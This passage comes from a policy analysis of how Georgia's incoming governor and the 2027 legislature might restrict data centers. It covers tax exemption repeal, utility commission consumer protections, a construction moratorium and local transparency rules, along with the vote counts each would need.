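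Georgia had no data center measure on its November ballot, so the results don't amount to a vote for a moratorium. Data centers did poorly in ballot measures nationally, according to Hansen. Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters told him that anger at data centers was a proxy for concern about affordability. In the AJC's October poll, 61% of voters opposed more data centers while Bottoms and Jackson were about even, so many of those opposed must have supported Jackson or been undecided.

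Jackson had also campaigned for guardrails, though he wanted communities to make the final decision, so voters who wanted stricter rules could have supported either candidate. The two candidates attacked each other over their histories with the industry. In September, Bottoms called on Jackson to sell his data center investments, according to *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry* (Bluestein, 2026).

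Investors could slow construction before lawmakers do. Hansen reports growing anxiety on Wall Street about AI companies and the debt used to build their data centers. A slowdown would make a moratorium seem less urgent but the chapter's consumer protections more important, because Georgia Power is already building plants for customers who might not arrive.

### What Bottoms has promised since winning

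On December 6, Bottoms told a gathering of legislators in Athens that she would sign an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers. She said it would "protect Georgia taxpayers and ratepayers". She also plans to urge lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemption. She did not mention the construction moratorium she had promised during the campaign. Her aides say she remains committed to it, according to Bluestein and colleagues.

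Bottoms may have left out the moratorium because she has not settled on a legal way to impose it, or because she wanted to begin with a proposal that Republicans might accept. The reason isn't clear from the speech alone. Repeal is the easier request, since the Republican Senate voted for it in February.

The promised order may cover less than it appears to. A governor can tell state recruiters to stop offering discretionary incentives, but the legislature wrote the sales tax exemption into law. If Bottoms told the revenue commissioner to stop issuing exemption certificates, a company that met the legal requirements could sue. Companies that already hold certificates would have a stronger claim.

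The order also wouldn't bind local development authorities, which grant property tax breaks. County commissioners have limited control over them too. In August the Fulton County Commission unanimously opposed further data center incentives, but Hansen (2026) reports in *Fulton leaders to development authorities* that it could only urge the authorities to stop.

### Which guardrails could pass in 2027

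The new legislature convenes on January 11, 2027. A bill needs 91 of 180 votes in the House, 29 of 56 in the Senate and the governor's signature. House Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes if they stay united. Republicans control the Senate, so Democrats have at most 27 seats there and would need at least two Republican votes. Senate leaders would also have to let the bill come to a vote.

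| Demand | Who could adopt it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Construction moratorium | Legislature | A new law |
| Transparency | Legislature statewide; local governments for projects they review | A new law or local rules |
| Enforceability | Legislature statewide; local bodies in their own contracts | A new law or local votes |
| Consumer protections | PSC for Georgia Power; legislature for all utilities | Three of five commissioners or a new law |
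| Clean energy | PSC for Georgia Power; legislature for all utilities | Three of five commissioners or a new law |
| Air protection | State Board of Natural Resources, which sets the rules EPD enforces, or legislature | A board majority or a new law |
| End of the tax exemption | Legislature | A new law |
| Community payments and job penalties | Legislature statewide; local bodies by negotiation | A new law or signed agreements |
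| Georgian contractors only | Legislature | A new law that would probably fail in court |

Repealing the exemption is the measure most likely to pass the legislature. The Senate has already passed a repeal bill. The House ignored it, but Democrats now control that chamber, and Bottoms wants to sign a repeal. However, Senate Republicans had wanted to use the revenue for property and income tax cuts, while Bottoms and House Democrats might prefer to spend it, so the bill could fail even if majorities in both chambers support repeal. Some Republicans may also be less willing to give a Democratic governor a victory.

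The PSC could adopt the consumer protections without the Senate. It approved its 2025 large load rules less than two months after Georgia Power proposed them, so it could probably adopt a published tariff during 2027. All three Democrats would have to agree unless a Republican joined them. Johnson, one of the three, supported the revised OpenAI contract in August, so she may prefer tougher contracts to a broader fight with the industry. A new rate class would take longer to affect bills because the PSC has frozen base rates through 2028.

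With the same three votes, the PSC could reject new gas plants or require cleaner power. But the plants it approved in December 2025 already have certificates, and Georgia Power's next full long-term plan isn't due until 2028.

Bottoms could have EPD study the combined emissions of existing diesel generators without asking lawmakers. Requiring Tier 4 controls would be harder because it would take a new rule, which would need public notice and comment. Bottoms also can't replace the whole Board of Natural Resources in January, since its members serve staggered terms and the Senate confirms the governor's choices.

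On transparency, Bottoms could tell the state's own recruiters not to sign NDAs, but a ban covering local authorities would need a law. Until then, cities and counties can require more disclosure themselves. Atlanta's zoning committee has advanced a rule that would require a special-use permit for every new data center, with estimates of its water and energy use, according to Thompson Hine. Such rules can reveal more before a vote, but they don't create the statewide public reports the chapter wants.

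A statewide minimum payment of $1 million per megawatt is much less likely to succeed, since it would face the legal problems of a mandatory fee and strong opposition from business groups. Counties can already negotiate smaller payments. A law requiring penalties in those agreements might be easier to pass because it wouldn't set the amount a company must offer.

The moratorium needs the same 29 Senate votes as repeal, but repeal would raise money that Republican senators could use for tax cuts, while a moratorium would mainly help their constituents who oppose nearby projects. A short pause limited to very large campuses, with an exception for communities that vote to accept them, would probably win more Republican votes than the chapter's version. It would also weaken the argument that the state is overriding local choice.

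Lawmakers could try to remove doubts about their power over land use by amending the state constitution. That would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 120 representatives and 38 senators, followed by a statewide vote in November 2028. An ordinary bill would be much faster. If one stalls in 2027, lawmakers can take it up again in 2028 without refiling it, because both sessions belong to the same legislative term.
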